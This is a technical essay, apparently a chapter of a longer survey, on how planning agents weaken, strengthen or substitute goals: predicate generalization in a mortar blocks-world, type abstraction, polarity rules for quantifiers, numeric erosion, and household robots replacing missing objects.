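The generalized goal is then at least as weak as the original. Generalizing `stable-on` to `on` makes the goal strictly weaker, because a dry joint satisfies `on` but not `stable-on`. The same axiom guarantees that specialization produces a goal at least as strong as the original.

The domain's actions also have to respect the axiom. In *4 Op-blocks world*, a standard encoding of the blocks world in a planning language, the stack action makes on(x,y), clear(x) and hand-empty true and makes holding(x) and clear(y) false. A cementing action has to keep all of these effects and add stable-on(x,y). If the designer instead replaces on(x,y) with stable-on(x,y), the first use of the action violates the axiom.

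Removing blocks can break it too. Suppose that the cementing action correctly adds both atoms, but the designer keeps the usual unstack action, which deletes on(x,y) but not stable-on(x,y). If the agent cements A to D and then unstacks A, the state contains holding(A) and stable-on(A,D). An agent with the goal stable-on(A,D) would count it as achieved while holding A, even though on(A,D), the supposedly weaker goal, would be false.

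A rule that derives on(x,y) from stable-on(x,y) doesn't fix this. Unstack deletes on(A,D), but stable-on(A,D) remains, so the rule immediately derives on(A,D) again. A is then both on D and in the agent's hand. The designer has to repair unstack itself, either by making it delete both atoms or by forbidding it on cemented blocks.

In general, the axiom holds in every state the agent can reach if the initial state obeys it, any action that adds stable-on(x,y) leaves on(x,y) true, and any action that deletes on(x,y) either also deletes stable-on(x,y) or cannot be executed while stable-on(x,y) holds. A designer can check each action once, before the agent runs.

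Moving the predicate of a negated atom up the hierarchy strengthens the goal, so an agent that wants to weaken the goal has to move the predicate down. For example, an agent that needs to take the tower apart later might have the goal "A is not stably on D". Moving the predicate up gives "A is not on D", which is stronger because it rules out dry joints as well as cemented ones. The number of states that satisfy the goal falls from 324 to 287. The published definitions avoid this problem only because their parameter is an unnegated atom.

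### The bar on leaf classes

The table describes specialization as the inverse of generalization, so an agent that generalized stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D) should be able to go back to stable-on(A,D) if another agent returns the mortar. The second precondition of specialization prevents this because it requires that the new predicate p′ not be a leaf, and stable-on is a leaf.

With touching, on and stable-on in a chain, the printed definitions allow these moves:

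| Current goal | Generalization gives | Specialization gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| touching(A,D) | nothing, because touching is the root | on(A,D) |
| on(A,D) | touching(A,D) | nothing, because stable-on is a leaf |
| stable-on(A,D) | on(A,D) | nothing, because it has no child |

If the hierarchy contains only on and stable-on, specialization can never apply to anything.

The 2017 version, *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems*, leaves the condition p′ ∉ L_C uncorrected and still calls specialization the inverse of generalization.

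The condition is probably on the wrong variable. It could be a deliberate precaution against overly specific goals, but that is hard to reconcile with the example, in which the agent starts with a leaf predicate as its goal. Specialization must not start from a leaf, because nothing lies below it, just as generalization must not start from the root, because nothing lies above it. The correct condition would therefore be p ∉ L_C, but even this is redundant, since the precondition already requires p to have a child. Deleting the condition would be the simplest repair.

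Without that repair, an irrelevant detail determines whether the agent can return to stable-on. If a designer adds a predicate such as very-stable-on beneath stable-on, stable-on is no longer a leaf and specialization can reach it, even if no action in the domain makes very-stable-on true.

The error may have gone unnoticed because the published example never specializes a goal after generalizing it. Dannenhauer and colleagues likewise describe only generalization in the MIDCA manual, where a demonstration script changes stable-on to on when resources run short.

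### Going up and coming back down

Even with the leaf condition removed, specialization does not always undo generalization. Suppose that an agent can also tie blocks together with string, and that the hierarchy contains tied-on as a second child of on. The agent has no mortar, so it generalizes stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D). Later it has resources to spare and specializes the goal. The precondition requires only some p′ whose superclass is on, so the agent can pick either stable-on or tied-on. If it picks tied-on, the two steps together amount to a sibling replacement. The goal now calls for a tied joint instead of a cemented one, and neither goal is weaker than the other.

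An agent that instead specializes on(A,D) to either child and then generalizes always returns to on(A,D), because each class has only one superclass.

This also means specialization, as written, is not a function, because the same goal and state can lead to two different results and the definition doesn't select one. Planning operators avoid this by making every choice a parameter. The action stack(A,D) has both blocks as parameters, so stacking A on C is a different action. Specialization could likewise take the new predicate as a parameter. Then specialize(on(A,D), stable-on) and specialize(on(A,D), tied-on) would be two transformations, each with one result.

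β takes only the state and the current goal as input, and generalization has already overwritten the original goal on the agenda. The agent therefore can't tell whether on(A,D) was originally a goal for a cemented joint or a request for a dry one. If surplus mortar alone triggers specialization, the agent will also cement joints that a user wanted dry. To restore an original goal, the agent would have to store it along with the changed version, and the published definitions don't include a way to do this.

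### One atom in the definition, three in the tower

The example that Cox's group ran has three atoms, not one, and changes two of them. MIDCA's planner finds no plan for the cemented tower, which violates an expectation, written by hand, that the planning phase should produce one. The monitoring cycle responds by adopting a goal of its own, which is to have an achievable goal, and makes a plan with a single action, transform-goal. Executing that action replaces the tower goal with

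{on(A,D), on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}.

The planner then finds a plan. (The example writes the monitoring cycle's goal as achievable(g), where g is the original tower. That goal remains false, since the agent still cannot build g. What the agent obtains is a different goal that it can achieve.)

The formal definition of generalization doesn't produce this result because its parameter is a single atom, and the tower is a conjunction of three. Applying the definition to each atom separately would avoid this mismatch, but the outcome would then depend on how the agent tests for a shortage.

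If the agent considers each atom on its own, it finds no shortage, because cementing A to D takes one piece of mortar and the agent has one. The same is true for the other two joints. The agent therefore leaves all three atoms unchanged, and the planner fails again.

If the agent compares the mortar with the needs of the whole tower, it finds a shortage, because three joints need three pieces. The shortage applies equally to each atom, so an agent that tests all three before changing any of them will generalize all three. It then builds the tower without mortar and leaves a piece unused. Kondrakunta and colleagues define goal change as a move to a similar goal with a minimal difference, but generalizing all three atoms changes the goal more than necessary.

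If specialization works and the agent treats any unused mortar as a surplus, it would switch between the cemented tower and the dry tower indefinitely. It would specialize all three atoms, returning to the original goal, then find a shortage and generalize all three again.

Changing one atom at a time avoids this, provided the agent repeats the test after every change:

1. Three joints need mortar and one piece is available, so generalize stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D).
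2. Two joints need mortar, so generalize stable-on(C,A) to on(C,A).
3. One joint needs mortar and one piece is available, so stop.

This yields exactly the goal in the published example if the agent takes the atoms in the order they appear. MIDCA may well do something like this, since its record of the run lists the three atoms as separate pending goals. But the definitions do not include this procedure.

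A definition that covers the tower would take both a goal g and one of its non-negated atoms, a = p(o₁, …, oₖ), as parameters. Its preconditions would be:

- p has a superclass p′ in the hierarchy;
- T entails that whatever satisfies p also satisfies p′;
- g as a whole needs more of some resource than the agent has;
- p′(o₁, …, oₖ) needs less of that resource than a does.

The result would be (g \ {a}) ∪ {p′(o₁, …, oₖ)}, so the other atoms stay unchanged. This definition also works for predicates with any number of arguments. The last precondition prevents pointless changes. Without it, an agent that had already generalized stable-on(A,D) could respond to the remaining shortage by weakening on(A,D) to touching(A,D), which saves no mortar.

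Each application passes the entailment test for refinements, so the goal never gets stronger. An agent that starts from the cemented tower with one piece of mortar chooses one of three atoms and then one of the remaining two, which makes six possible sequences. These lead to the three goals from the previous section that have one cemented joint and two dry ones, and the definition does not rank those goals either.

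### Where the change takes place

Cox's group also describes a way to change goals inside a hierarchical planner, rather than in the monitoring cycle. The planner breaks a task into smaller tasks by following methods that a designer has written. The designer adds a precondition to the method for building a tower, so that the method cements the next block if mortar is available and stacks the block dry if not.

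*Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* compares the two versions. The planner's version needs no failed planning attempt and no extra reasoning cycle, but the designer must write knowledge about substitutes into the methods. The monitoring version takes more computation, but it works with any planner and produces an explicit record of the change that the agent can reason about.

A method can switch to dry stacking without containing a transformation, a hierarchy or a changed goal. The agent may still have stable-on(A,D) on its agenda when the plan ends, and a check against that goal would then find that the plan has failed. An observer would have to read the methods to tell whether the agent has settled for a weaker goal.

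The way a designer represents mortar also determines whether generalization is the right operation. Kondrakunta and colleagues describe a version of the construction domain that has regular blocks and mortar blocks, rather than a mortar resource that changes the predicate from on to stable-on. Towers built with mortar blocks are sturdy. An agent that runs out of mortar blocks has no stable-on predicate to generalize, so it has to accept a different type of block, which changes the goal's arguments but not its predicate.

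## What happens when a goal's arguments are changed instead?

An agent that has run out of mortar blocks can keep the goal's predicate, on, and accept an ordinary block instead. Cox's group calls this change abstraction and its opposite concretion, but it formally defines only generalization and specialization, which change the predicate. The same pattern does not work for arguments. Generalization always gives a well-formed goal because a more general predicate is still a predicate. But replacing truck1 in at(truck1,depot) with its class gives at(truck,depot), which means that a class of objects is at the depot. The agent needs a variable to express that some member of the class should be there.

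### From one truck to some vehicle

Written out with variables, two steps of abstraction look like this:

at(truck1, depot)

∃x[Truck]: at(x, depot)

∃x[Vehicle]: at(x, depot)

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and the brackets give the type of x, so the middle goal is "some truck is at the depot". The notation comes from order-sorted logic, which adds a type hierarchy to first-order logic. *Order-Sorted Intensional Logic* (Marković and Denecker, 2025) defines an order-sorted vocabulary as a set of types, a set of predicate and function symbols, a subtype relation, and a signature that gives the types of each symbol's arguments. All other types are subtypes of one type, the universe. A formula is well-typed if every argument has the type its position requires, or a subtype of it. If the predicate "at" takes a vehicle and a place, at(truck1,depot) is well-typed because trucks are vehicles, but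 at(depot,truck1) is not.

Each step weakens the goal or leaves it equivalent. If truck1 is at the depot, then some truck is, and since every truck is a vehicle, some vehicle is too. This reasoning uses the facts that truck1 is a truck and that trucks are vehicles, which can go into the background theory T because they hold in every state. If the company owns only one truck, replacing "truck1 is at the depot" with "some truck is at the depot" leaves the goal equivalent, because both hold in the same states.

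Negation creates a difficulty because a quantifier has a scope and a constant does not. Suppose the goal is "truck1 is not on the bridge". Replacing truck1 could give "some truck is not on the bridge", which is weaker, or "no truck is on the bridge", which is stronger. A definition of abstraction can avoid the ambiguity by always putting the quantifier in front of the whole goal:

abstract(g, c, τ) = ∃x[τ]: g[c := x],

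where g[c := x] is g with x in place of every occurrence of the constant c. The preconditions are that c has type τ and that the result is well-typed. The new goal is then at least as weak as g, whatever g contains, because any state that satisfies g also satisfies the new goal with c as the value of x. As in anti-unification, reusing the variable keeps conditions on one object together, so {at(truck1,depot), fuelled(truck1)} becomes a goal for one truck that is both fuelled and at the depot.

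A further abstraction replaces τ with a supertype. Concretion replaces τ with a subtype, or x with a particular object of type τ. As with specialization, the definition should take the new type or object as a parameter.

The requirement that the result be well-typed can block an abstraction. Suppose hitched(x,trailer1) accepts only trucks as its first argument. Then ∃x[Vehicle]: hitched(x,trailer1) is ill-typed. Marković and Denecker discuss the same problem with a cat called Tom and a predicate, bark, that applies only to dogs. The formula bark(tom) could mean "Tom is a dog and barks" or "if Tom is a dog, he barks", so they reject it as ambiguous and add explicit type conditions, called guards, for both readings. For the trailer, the guarded goals are:

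∃x[Vehicle]: Truck(x) ∧ hitched(x, trailer1)

∃x[Vehicle]: Truck(x) ⇒ hitched(x, trailer1)

The goal with ∧ ("and") is equivalent to the one the agent started with. The goal with ⇒ ("if … then") is true whenever the company owns a van, even if the trailer never moves, because a van is a vehicle that isn't a truck. Neither goal helps an agent that has no working truck. If vans can pull the trailer, the designer has to change the signature of hitched.

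### Planning for a goal with a variable

Many planners would not accept these quantified goals. *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026), for example, still defines a goal as a set of ground literals. *Learning to Ground Existentially Quantified Goals* (Funkquist, Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2024) deals with goals that contain variables because people giving instructions often describe objects instead of naming them, as in "put the large yellow ball next to the blue package". A state satisfies such a goal if some substitution of objects for the variables turns every atom of the goal into an atom of the state.

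Even checking whether a single state satisfies the goal is NP-hard, because a goal can encode colouring a graph so that neighbouring vertices differ, with one variable for each vertex's colour. The standard workaround lists every substitution and adds a dummy action that leads from each one to a new dummy goal. With 20 vehicles and three variables there are 8,000 substitutions, and each extra variable multiplies the number by 20.

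Abstraction can make a goal easier to achieve but harder to plan for. A quantified goal takes as many actions as the substitution that needs the fewest. If truck1 needs nine actions to reach the depot and truck2 needs four, "some truck is at the depot" takes four actions. Funkquist and colleagues train a neural network on small problems to estimate these action counts, then use it on larger problems to fill in the variables one at a time, each time picking the object with the lowest estimate. An ordinary planner can then solve the resulting goal.

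Filling in a variable is a concretion. An agent that generalizes truck1 to "some truck" and then fills in truck2 therefore produces a sibling replacement. Generalizing and then specializing a predicate can do the same.

### Why the direction depends on position

Moving a type up the hierarchy can also strengthen a goal. "All trucks are safe", written ∀x[Truck]: safe(x), becomes "all vehicles are safe", which requires vans to be safe too.

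Rewriting the types as predicates shows where the difference comes from. *Distributed agent-based automated theorem proving in order-sorted first-order logic* (2016) uses a version of the logic in which each type has a one-place predicate of the same name. With these predicates, the typed goals become:

∃x[Truck]: safe(x) is ∃x: Truck(x) ∧ safe(x)

∀x[Truck]: safe(x) is ∀x: Truck(x) ⇒ safe(x)

In the existential goal, being a truck is part of what the goal requires, so changing Truck to Vehicle relaxes a requirement. In the universal goal, only trucks have to be safe, so the same change extends the requirement to more objects. Negating either goal reverses the effect.

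Suppose a company owns truck1, truck2 and van1, and each is either safe or unsafe, which makes eight states.

| Goal about trucks | States | Goal about vehicles | States | Effect of moving up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some truck is safe | 6 | Some vehicle is safe | 7 | weaker |
| All trucks are safe | 2 | All vehicles are safe | 1 | stronger |
| No truck is safe | 2 | No vehicle is safe | 1 | stronger |
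| Not all trucks are safe | 6 | Not all vehicles are safe | 7 | weaker |

Linguists have studied the same pattern in words such as "some", "all" and "most", which they treat as relations between two sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* calls the set named by the noun the restriction and the other set the scope. In "all trucks are safe", the trucks are the restriction and the safe things are the scope. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) defines "every" as the relation that holds between A and B when A ⊆ B. If B grows, A is still a subset of it, but if A grows, it may not be. An "all" goal therefore gets stronger when its type moves up and weaker when its predicate does.

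Under this definition, concretion can produce a goal that has already been achieved. If a company has no tankers, an agent that moves "all vehicles are safe" down to "all tankers are safe" has nothing left to do, because the empty set is a subset of every set. With "some" in place of "all", the same move would produce an impossible goal.

The directions for other quantifiers are as follows, where "weaker" and "stronger" include the case in which the goal stays equivalent.

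| Quantifier | Moving the type up | Moving the predicate up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| some, at least three | weaker | weaker |
| all | stronger | weaker |
| no, at most three | stronger | stronger |
| most | no fixed direction | weaker |
| exactly three | no fixed direction | no fixed direction |

"Most" has no fixed direction in its type. Suppose a company has three trucks and four vans. If only two trucks are safe, most trucks are safe but most vehicles are not. If only the four vans are safe, most vehicles are safe but most trucks are not. "Exactly three" is easier to handle because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is a conjunction of "at least three" and "at most three". An agent can weaken the goal by dropping the upper limit, then weaken it again by changing "at least three trucks" to "at least three vehicles".

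### A rule of polarity

For longer formulas, an agent can find the direction by counting the reversals from the type or predicate it wants to move outward to the whole goal. A negation, the "if" part of a conditional, the restriction of "all", and either position of "no" each count as one reversal.

- With an even number of reversals (including zero), moving up gives a goal that is at least as weak.
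- With an odd number, moving up gives a goal that is at least as strong.
- If the path passes through a position with no fixed direction, such as the restriction of "most", the count does not settle the matter.

In "not all trucks are safe", "all" and "not" each reverse the direction for the type, so moving the type up weakens the goal. Only "not" reverses it for the predicate "safe", so moving the predicate up strengthens the goal. *HELP* (2019), a dataset for testing how well neural networks make such inferences, uses the same principle for English sentences. Negation reverses the direction, and a further negative or conditional context reverses it again. The rule also covers "A is not stably on D", which gets stronger when its predicate moves up from "stably on" to "on".

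Two changes can be made at once if each weakens the goal. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) gives the example of "every person bought a movie ticket", which entails "every young person bought a ticket". The type narrows from "person" to "young person", and the predicate broadens from "bought a movie ticket" to "bought a ticket".

The rule applies to one occurrence at a time, which matters when a type appears twice. Suppose the goal is "some truck is at the depot and no truck is on the bridge". Replacing "truck" with "vehicle" throughout weakens the first half and strengthens the second. Only the old goal holds if a truck is at the depot and the only vehicle on the bridge is a van. If the only vehicle at the depot is a van and the bridge is empty, only the new goal holds. To weaken the goal, an agent should change only the first occurrence.

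### Raising and lowering values

Escalation moves an argument up a scale, and erosion moves it down. Lowering a number can either weaken or strengthen a goal, although the name "erosion" suggests only weakening. For example, an agent might read a battery's charge in whole percentages from 0 to 100, and erosion might lower each number in its goal by 10.

| Original goal | Readings that satisfy it | Eroded goal | Readings that satisfy it | Effect |
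| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least 80 percent | 21 | at least 70 percent | 31 | weaker |
| at most 80 percent | 81 | at most 70 percent | 71 | stronger |
| exactly 80 percent | 1 | exactly 70 percent | 1 | incompatible |
| from 60 to 80 percent | 21 | from 50 to 70 percent | 21 | neither |

The "exactly" row matters most for goals in the simple form that planners use. An atom such as height(tower,10) normally gives the actual height. Lowering the number to 9 produces a different goal, and no state can satisfy both, even if the designer thinks of the change as a relaxation. Lowering bond(A,D,strong) to bond(A,D,medium) has the same effect if each joint has exactly one grade. Erosion weakens these goals only if the atom expresses a minimum, as in bond-at-least(A,D,strong), and T includes the rule that a joint which meets one grade also meets every lower grade.

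Researchers who learn descriptions of sensor data have worked out the polarity of numbers in more detail, using signal temporal logic, a language for describing how measured quantities change over time. In *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (2019), the formula "x is greater than c at some time between 0 and τ" has a deadline τ with positive polarity and a threshold c with negative polarity. *Graph Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Identification* (2019) explains that a number has positive polarity if increasing it makes the formula easier to satisfy. It also ranks choices of numbers by one-way implication, the relation between a goal and a weaker goal.

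Extending a deadline can either weaken or strengthen a goal, as can generalizing a type. Extending a period from four hours to six weakens the goal that the charge exceed 80 percent at some time in the period, but strengthens the goal that it stay below 80 percent throughout. As with vehicles, the effect depends on whether the goal concerns some moments or all of them.

A number that occurs twice can cause the same trouble as a repeated type. In "the charge is between c and c + 20", lowering c relaxes the lower limit but tightens the upper one. *Logic-based Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data* (2016) notes that replacing a repeated parameter with distinct ones can sometimes restore a fixed direction. If the agent writes "between c and d" instead, it can lower c from 60 to 50 and keep d at 80, which weakens the goal.

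### Wholes and their parts

In a partonomy, replacing a whole with one of its parts can weaken or strengthen a goal, depending on how the predicate relates the whole to its parts. Securing a town means securing all of it, so secured(town) entails secured(centre), and changing the goal from the town to the centre weakens it. A building counts as damaged if any part of it is, so damaged(roof) entails damaged(building) but not the reverse, and changing the goal from the building to the roof strengthens it.

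The tower illustrates both cases. Its four blocks can be painted or unpainted in 16 patterns, of which one satisfies painted(tower) and eight satisfy painted(D). If each block is instead damaged or intact, 15 of the 16 patterns satisfy damaged(tower) and eight satisfy damaged(D). Agents more often aim to avoid damage, and that goal contains a negation. "The building is not damaged" entails "the roof is not damaged", so moving down from the building to the roof weakens the goal.

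Some predicates, such as those for height, belong to neither group. *Should Terminology Principles be re-examined?* (2016) points out that whatever is stipulated of a genus also holds of its species, but that no similar rule links a whole and its parts in either direction. A designer who wants part-whole moves to weaken goals therefore needs an axiom for each predicate, such as "if x is secured and y is part of x, then y is secured".

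Sources disagree about whether parthood is an ordering. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) reports that the literature describes it as reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric, although researchers question the transitivity. *Should Terminology Principles be re-examined?* denies that it defines an order. An agent can move a goal down several levels without settling this question. If secured(town) entails secured(centre), and secured(centre) entails secured(town-hall), then secured(town) entails secured(town-hall), whether or not the town hall counts as a part of the town.

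### Exchanging types for predicates

Whether a change counts as abstraction or generalization can depend on how the designer encoded the domain. In *HyperTensioN*, Magnaguagno, Meneguzzi and de Silva describe a planning compiler that moves type information into predicates. In their example, the predicate `at` relates any object to a position, and `person` and `vehicle` are subtypes of `object`. The action `move` applies only to vehicles, but a planner looking for matching atoms may still waste time checking those about people. The compiler splits `at` into `at-vehicle` and `at-person` and rewrites the actions, the initial state and the goal to match. It can also infer types from one-place predicates that never change, such as `person(x)`.

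The new predicate satisfies the rule

at-vehicle(x,y) if and only if Vehicle(x) ∧ at(x,y).

So ∃x[Vehicle]: at(x,depot) is equivalent to ∃x: at-vehicle(x,depot). Abstracting the type from vehicle to object in the original goal has the same effect as generalizing the predicate from at-vehicle to at in the compiled goal. The two versions of the construction domain are related similarly. If stable-on(x,y) simply meant that x is a mortar block on y, an agent could either generalize "some block is stably on D" or abstract "some mortar block is on D" and reach the same goal.

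When a goal names a specific object, generalizing its predicate may not weaken it. Generalizing at-vehicle(truck1,depot) to at(truck1,depot) produces an equivalent goal because truck1 is a vehicle in every state. Likewise, if A is a mortar block by type, stable-on(A,D) and on(A,D) are equivalent, and the agent can weaken the goal only by no longer requiring A specifically.

The exchange also fails for universal goals. "All vehicles are at the depot" is not equivalent to ∀x: at-vehicle(x,depot), which requires everything in the domain to be a vehicle and at the depot. In a universal goal, the type belongs in the "if" part of a conditional, but at-vehicle makes it part of the requirement. An agent that confused the two kinds of change would also misjudge whether a change strengthens or weakens the goal, because a more general type strengthens a universal goal while a more general predicate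 weakens it.

Compilation can remove the structure an agent needs to change its goal. Magnaguagno and colleagues split predicates only by the lowest types in the hierarchy, though they say the method extends easily to intermediate types. If vehicle had the subtypes truck and van, the compiled domain would contain at-truck and at-van, and "some vehicle is at the depot" would have to become "some truck or some van is at the depot". If the compiled domain no longer contains at, the agent has no parent predicate to generalize to. The agent should therefore change the goal before compiling it, or keep the original hierarchy and the rules that connect the two vocabularies.

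### Goals about a type of object

Classical planning starts with a fixed list of objects, but some environments keep adding new ones. *Beyond the Rational Player* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2013) describes a program that learns to play Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations and keep founding new cities. The program cannot name a city in a goal before the city exists, so it uses type-level goals, such as maximizing the food surplus in cities, which mention a type but no particular member of it.

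The goal contains a term for a generic city, which Hinrichs and Forbus treat like a universally quantified variable. Replacing a particular city with this term makes the goal more demanding, but replacing truck1 with "some truck" makes it less demanding, even though both changes replace an object with its type. A type name used as an argument therefore needs a convention for whether it means every instance or some instance. *Ontology-based inference for causal explanation* (2010) requires a designer to label each argument of a predicate as universal or existential. For "own", the thing owned is existential, so owning a truck entails owning a vehicle. The owner is universal, so what holds of drivers in general also holds of taxi drivers.

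The generic city at first included rival players' cities, so Hinrichs and Forbus narrowed it to the cities that the current player owns. They identify that player by role because the name changes between games. By the polarity rule, narrowing the type in a universal goal should weaken the goal. The rule applies to goals with a threshold. For example, "Every city has a food surplus of at least 2" is stronger than the same goal restricted to the player's own cities. The rule doesn't apply directly to "maximize", which sets no level that a state either reaches or misses.

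A universal goal can also become more demanding even if nobody changes it. Each time the player founds a city, the goal "every city I own has a food surplus of at least 2" covers one more city. A new city can't make an existential goal harder to satisfy, and may make it easier.

The program orders the goals in its lattice by cause rather than by weakness. It learns from an instructor's demonstration that the food produced on a map tile raises the food production of the city that works the tile. It then makes maximizing food on those tiles a subgoal of maximizing food in cities. This resembles a move from a whole to its parts, but achieving the subgoal contributes to the parent goal and does not follow from achieving it.

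Recomputing these links for every decision was too slow, so the program stores them under short names. Retrieving a stored link is 36 to 250 times faster than computing it. Since the goals aren't tied to any particular city, the program can reuse the whole lattice in the next game.

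## What do substitution and retraction do to a goal?

The operations described so far move one part of a goal a step at a time. Substitution exchanges a goal, or something in it, for something else, and retraction removes it. Researchers use "substitution" for at least three changes, which relate the new goal to the old one in different ways:

| Change | Example | How the new goal stands to the old |
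| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent replacement | {stable-on(A,D)} becomes {stable-on(A,D), on(A,D)} | the same states satisfy both |
| Sibling replacement | at(truck1,depot) becomes at(truck2,depot) | usually neither is weaker |
| Switching to another goal the agent already has | a driver stops following its route and tries to regain control of the car | no fixed relation |

### Equivalent goals

In the 2016 list of transformations, replacing a goal is substitution only if the new goal is equivalent to the old one. The equivalence can be purely logical, as when De Morgan's laws turn "it is not the case that A or B is on D" into "A is not on D and B is not on D". The second form is useful for a planner that accepts only conjunctions of atoms and negated atoms. The equivalence can also depend on the background theory T, as in the table's example.

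If an agent has run out of mortar and can't reach any state that satisfies its goal g, switching to an equivalent goal won't help, because it can't reach a state that satisfies that goal either.

Transformations work on a goal as it is written, so the same transformation can have different effects on equivalent goals. For example, {stable-on(A,D), on(A,D)} is equivalent to {stable-on(A,D)} because stable-on(A,D) implies on(A,D). Retracting stable-on(A,D) from the first leaves on(A,D), but retracting it from the second leaves the empty goal. If retraction is meant to remove as little as possible, the agent should write out what follows from the goal before retracting anything.

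### One step up and one step down

A sibling replacement amounts to one step up a hierarchy and one step down to a different child, as in the earlier move from truck1 through "some truck" to truck2. The step up weakens the goal and the step down strengthens it, so the combination has no fixed direction:

- Both goals can hold at once, as when both trucks are at the depot.
- They can exclude each other, as on(A,D) and on(A,C) do, because A can't sit on two blocks.
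- One can be weaker after all. If a designer places on and stable-on side by side under touching, replacing stable-on with on is formally a sibling replacement, but it weakens the goal.

The old and new goals both entail the parent goal, provided that both steps obey the conditions for weakening and strengthening. For example, whichever truck arrives, some truck is at the depot. So the replacement preserves everything that follows from the parent goal. How much that is depends on how far up the hierarchy the agent had to go. If the nearest common parent of the two arguments is "object", the replacement preserves almost nothing.

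In a conjunction, the agent also has to replace the right occurrences. Suppose the goal is the dry tower {on(A,D), on(C,A), on(B,C)}, but block A is missing and a fifth block, E, is available. Replacing every A with E gives the same tower with E in A's place. Replacing only the first A gives {on(E,D), on(C,A), on(B,C)}, which still requires the missing block. Replacing every A with B gives {on(B,D), on(C,B), on(B,C)}, which is impossible because B and C would have to sit on each other.

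### Switching to a goal the agent already has

Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues (2013), in *Goal Substitution in Response to Surprises*, use "substitution" in yet another sense. Their agent drives a simulated car through a grid of city streets with a patch of ice on one corner. When the car loses traction in the turn, the ordinary controller turns the wheel further, as it would on a dry road, and the car crashes into the building on the far corner. With a reflective layer added, the agent detects that the car isn't responding as predicted. It suspends the goal of following its route and prioritizes two background goals, regaining control and avoiding a crash. It steers in the direction the car is moving and brakes, misses the turn, and stops beyond the ice.

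The agent already had both goals, "follow the route" and "regain control", and changed which one it was acting on. It didn't derive the second from the first by moving anything along a hierarchy. Neither goal is weaker than the other, since a car can be under control on the wrong street or slide out of control on the right one. In the terms Cox's group uses, this is closer to selecting a goal than to changing one.

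The agent also keeps its route goal. Once the car has traction again, the agent resumes its normal goals, sees that it has passed the intersection and plans a new route to the same destination. The safety goals return to the background. If the agent had retracted the route goal instead of suspending it, it would have been safely past the ice but without a destination.

### Robots that replace a missing object

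Object replacement has become a practical problem for household robots, which often can't find the object their instructions name. Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, tested three planners on seven simulated household tasks, replacing the target objects with acceptable substitutes in some runs. They scored each planner by the share of requirements it met, with a deduction for using more actions than a human did. Compared with runs where the original objects were present, the substitutes raised one planner's score by 9.9 percentage points, lowered another's by 12.7 and lowered the third's by only 1.1. Muriki and colleagues don't know why the first planner improved, so the experiment doesn't show whether substitution is hard or easy in general.

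A benchmark can hide a goal change. If the instructions ask for a jug but the scoring also accepts a pitcher, the robot's goal is already "a jug or a pitcher is on the table", and a robot that brings the pitcher achieves it without changing it. *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search* (2026) states the alternatives in the goal. Its breakfast robot has to bring either a boiled egg in a bowl or a peeled apple or tomato on a plate to a bed, so switching from the egg to the tomato changes only the plan.

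Replacing a missing tool often leaves the goal unchanged, too. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) took a toy hockey stick away from a robot that could use it to pull a puck towards itself, and offered the robot canes, crowbars and a selfie stick instead. The goal is for the puck to be within reach. Replacing the stick doesn't change this goal because the stick isn't part of it. The goal would have to change only if it included the stick, as holding(stick) does.

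Their method is still relevant to sibling replacement because it identifies which parent class matters. The robot simulates the task with altered versions of the original tool, changing one feature at a time, and keeps the features that affect success. For pulling, these include the length and mass of the stick and the angle of its head, while the thickness of the blade hardly matters. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the angled head would be irrelevant for a paperweight. The useful parent of "hockey stick" therefore changes with the task, unlike a fixed class such as "sports equipment". For pulling, it is something like "light enough to lift, long enough and bent at the end".

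The robot found 90 percent of the tools suitable for pulling, 40 percent for scooping sweets from a bowl and 66.7 percent for reaching a high shelf by standing on something. Two methods that compare images found half of the pulling tools and none of the scooping tools. A model trained to recognize what objects are for did no better on those two tasks, but it matched the robot's 66.7 percent on reaching, where ordinary categories happen to fit the task.

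An earlier system, *AutoGPT+P* (2024), generalizes and then specializes more explicitly. When it can't find an object the user asked for, it uses a language model to select which of the object's affordances (the actions it makes possible) matter for the task. It discards everything in the scene that lacks any of them. The language model then picks the remaining object most similar to the missing one with respect to the rarest of these affordances. *From Multi-modal Property Dataset to Robot-centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* (2019) instead compares the overall properties of objects. Its program and 21 human experts chose similar substitutes in all 11 scenarios, but each scenario offered only five randomly selected candidates, so many of the choices may have been easy.

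How far up the hierarchy the agent has to go also affects whether a robot can manage the replacement. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed robots videos of people doing tasks, then changed the objects in the robot's own scene. For example, a person makes tea with a tea bag, but the robot has either loose tea leaves, which belong to the same category, or only matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steep. Across nine models, performance stayed stable when the replacement came from the same category and collapsed when it had a different function. The hierarchy doesn't determine whether matcha serves the same purpose as tea. Zhou and colleagues left out replacements with a different function for a few tasks, such as handling hazardous liquids, where substitution would be ill-defined or unsafe.

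The reason for a substitution can add conditions to the goal. *A Survey on Food Ingredient Substitutions* (Kim, 2025) covers systems that replace ingredients because they are missing and systems that replace them because of allergies or diets. A cook who has run out of milk may be able to use diluted cream. But if a guest is allergic to milk, the goal gains the conjunct "contains no dairy", which rules out cream even though it is a close sibling of milk in the hierarchy.

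Some designers don't let the robot choose a substitute. The instructions for *CarryOn* (2026), a robot assistant, forbid it to substitute the target object, on the grounds that nobody can undo an action on the wrong object later, while a quick report that the object is missing allows a correction. *SG-CoT* (2026) lets the user choose. When the user asks the robot to put a blue block in a purple bowl that isn't there, the robot says the bowl is missing and asks where to put the block instead. The user names a green bowl. This is still a sibling replacement, but the robot doesn't have to guess which features of the purple bowl mattered.

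### Removing a conjunct and removing a goal

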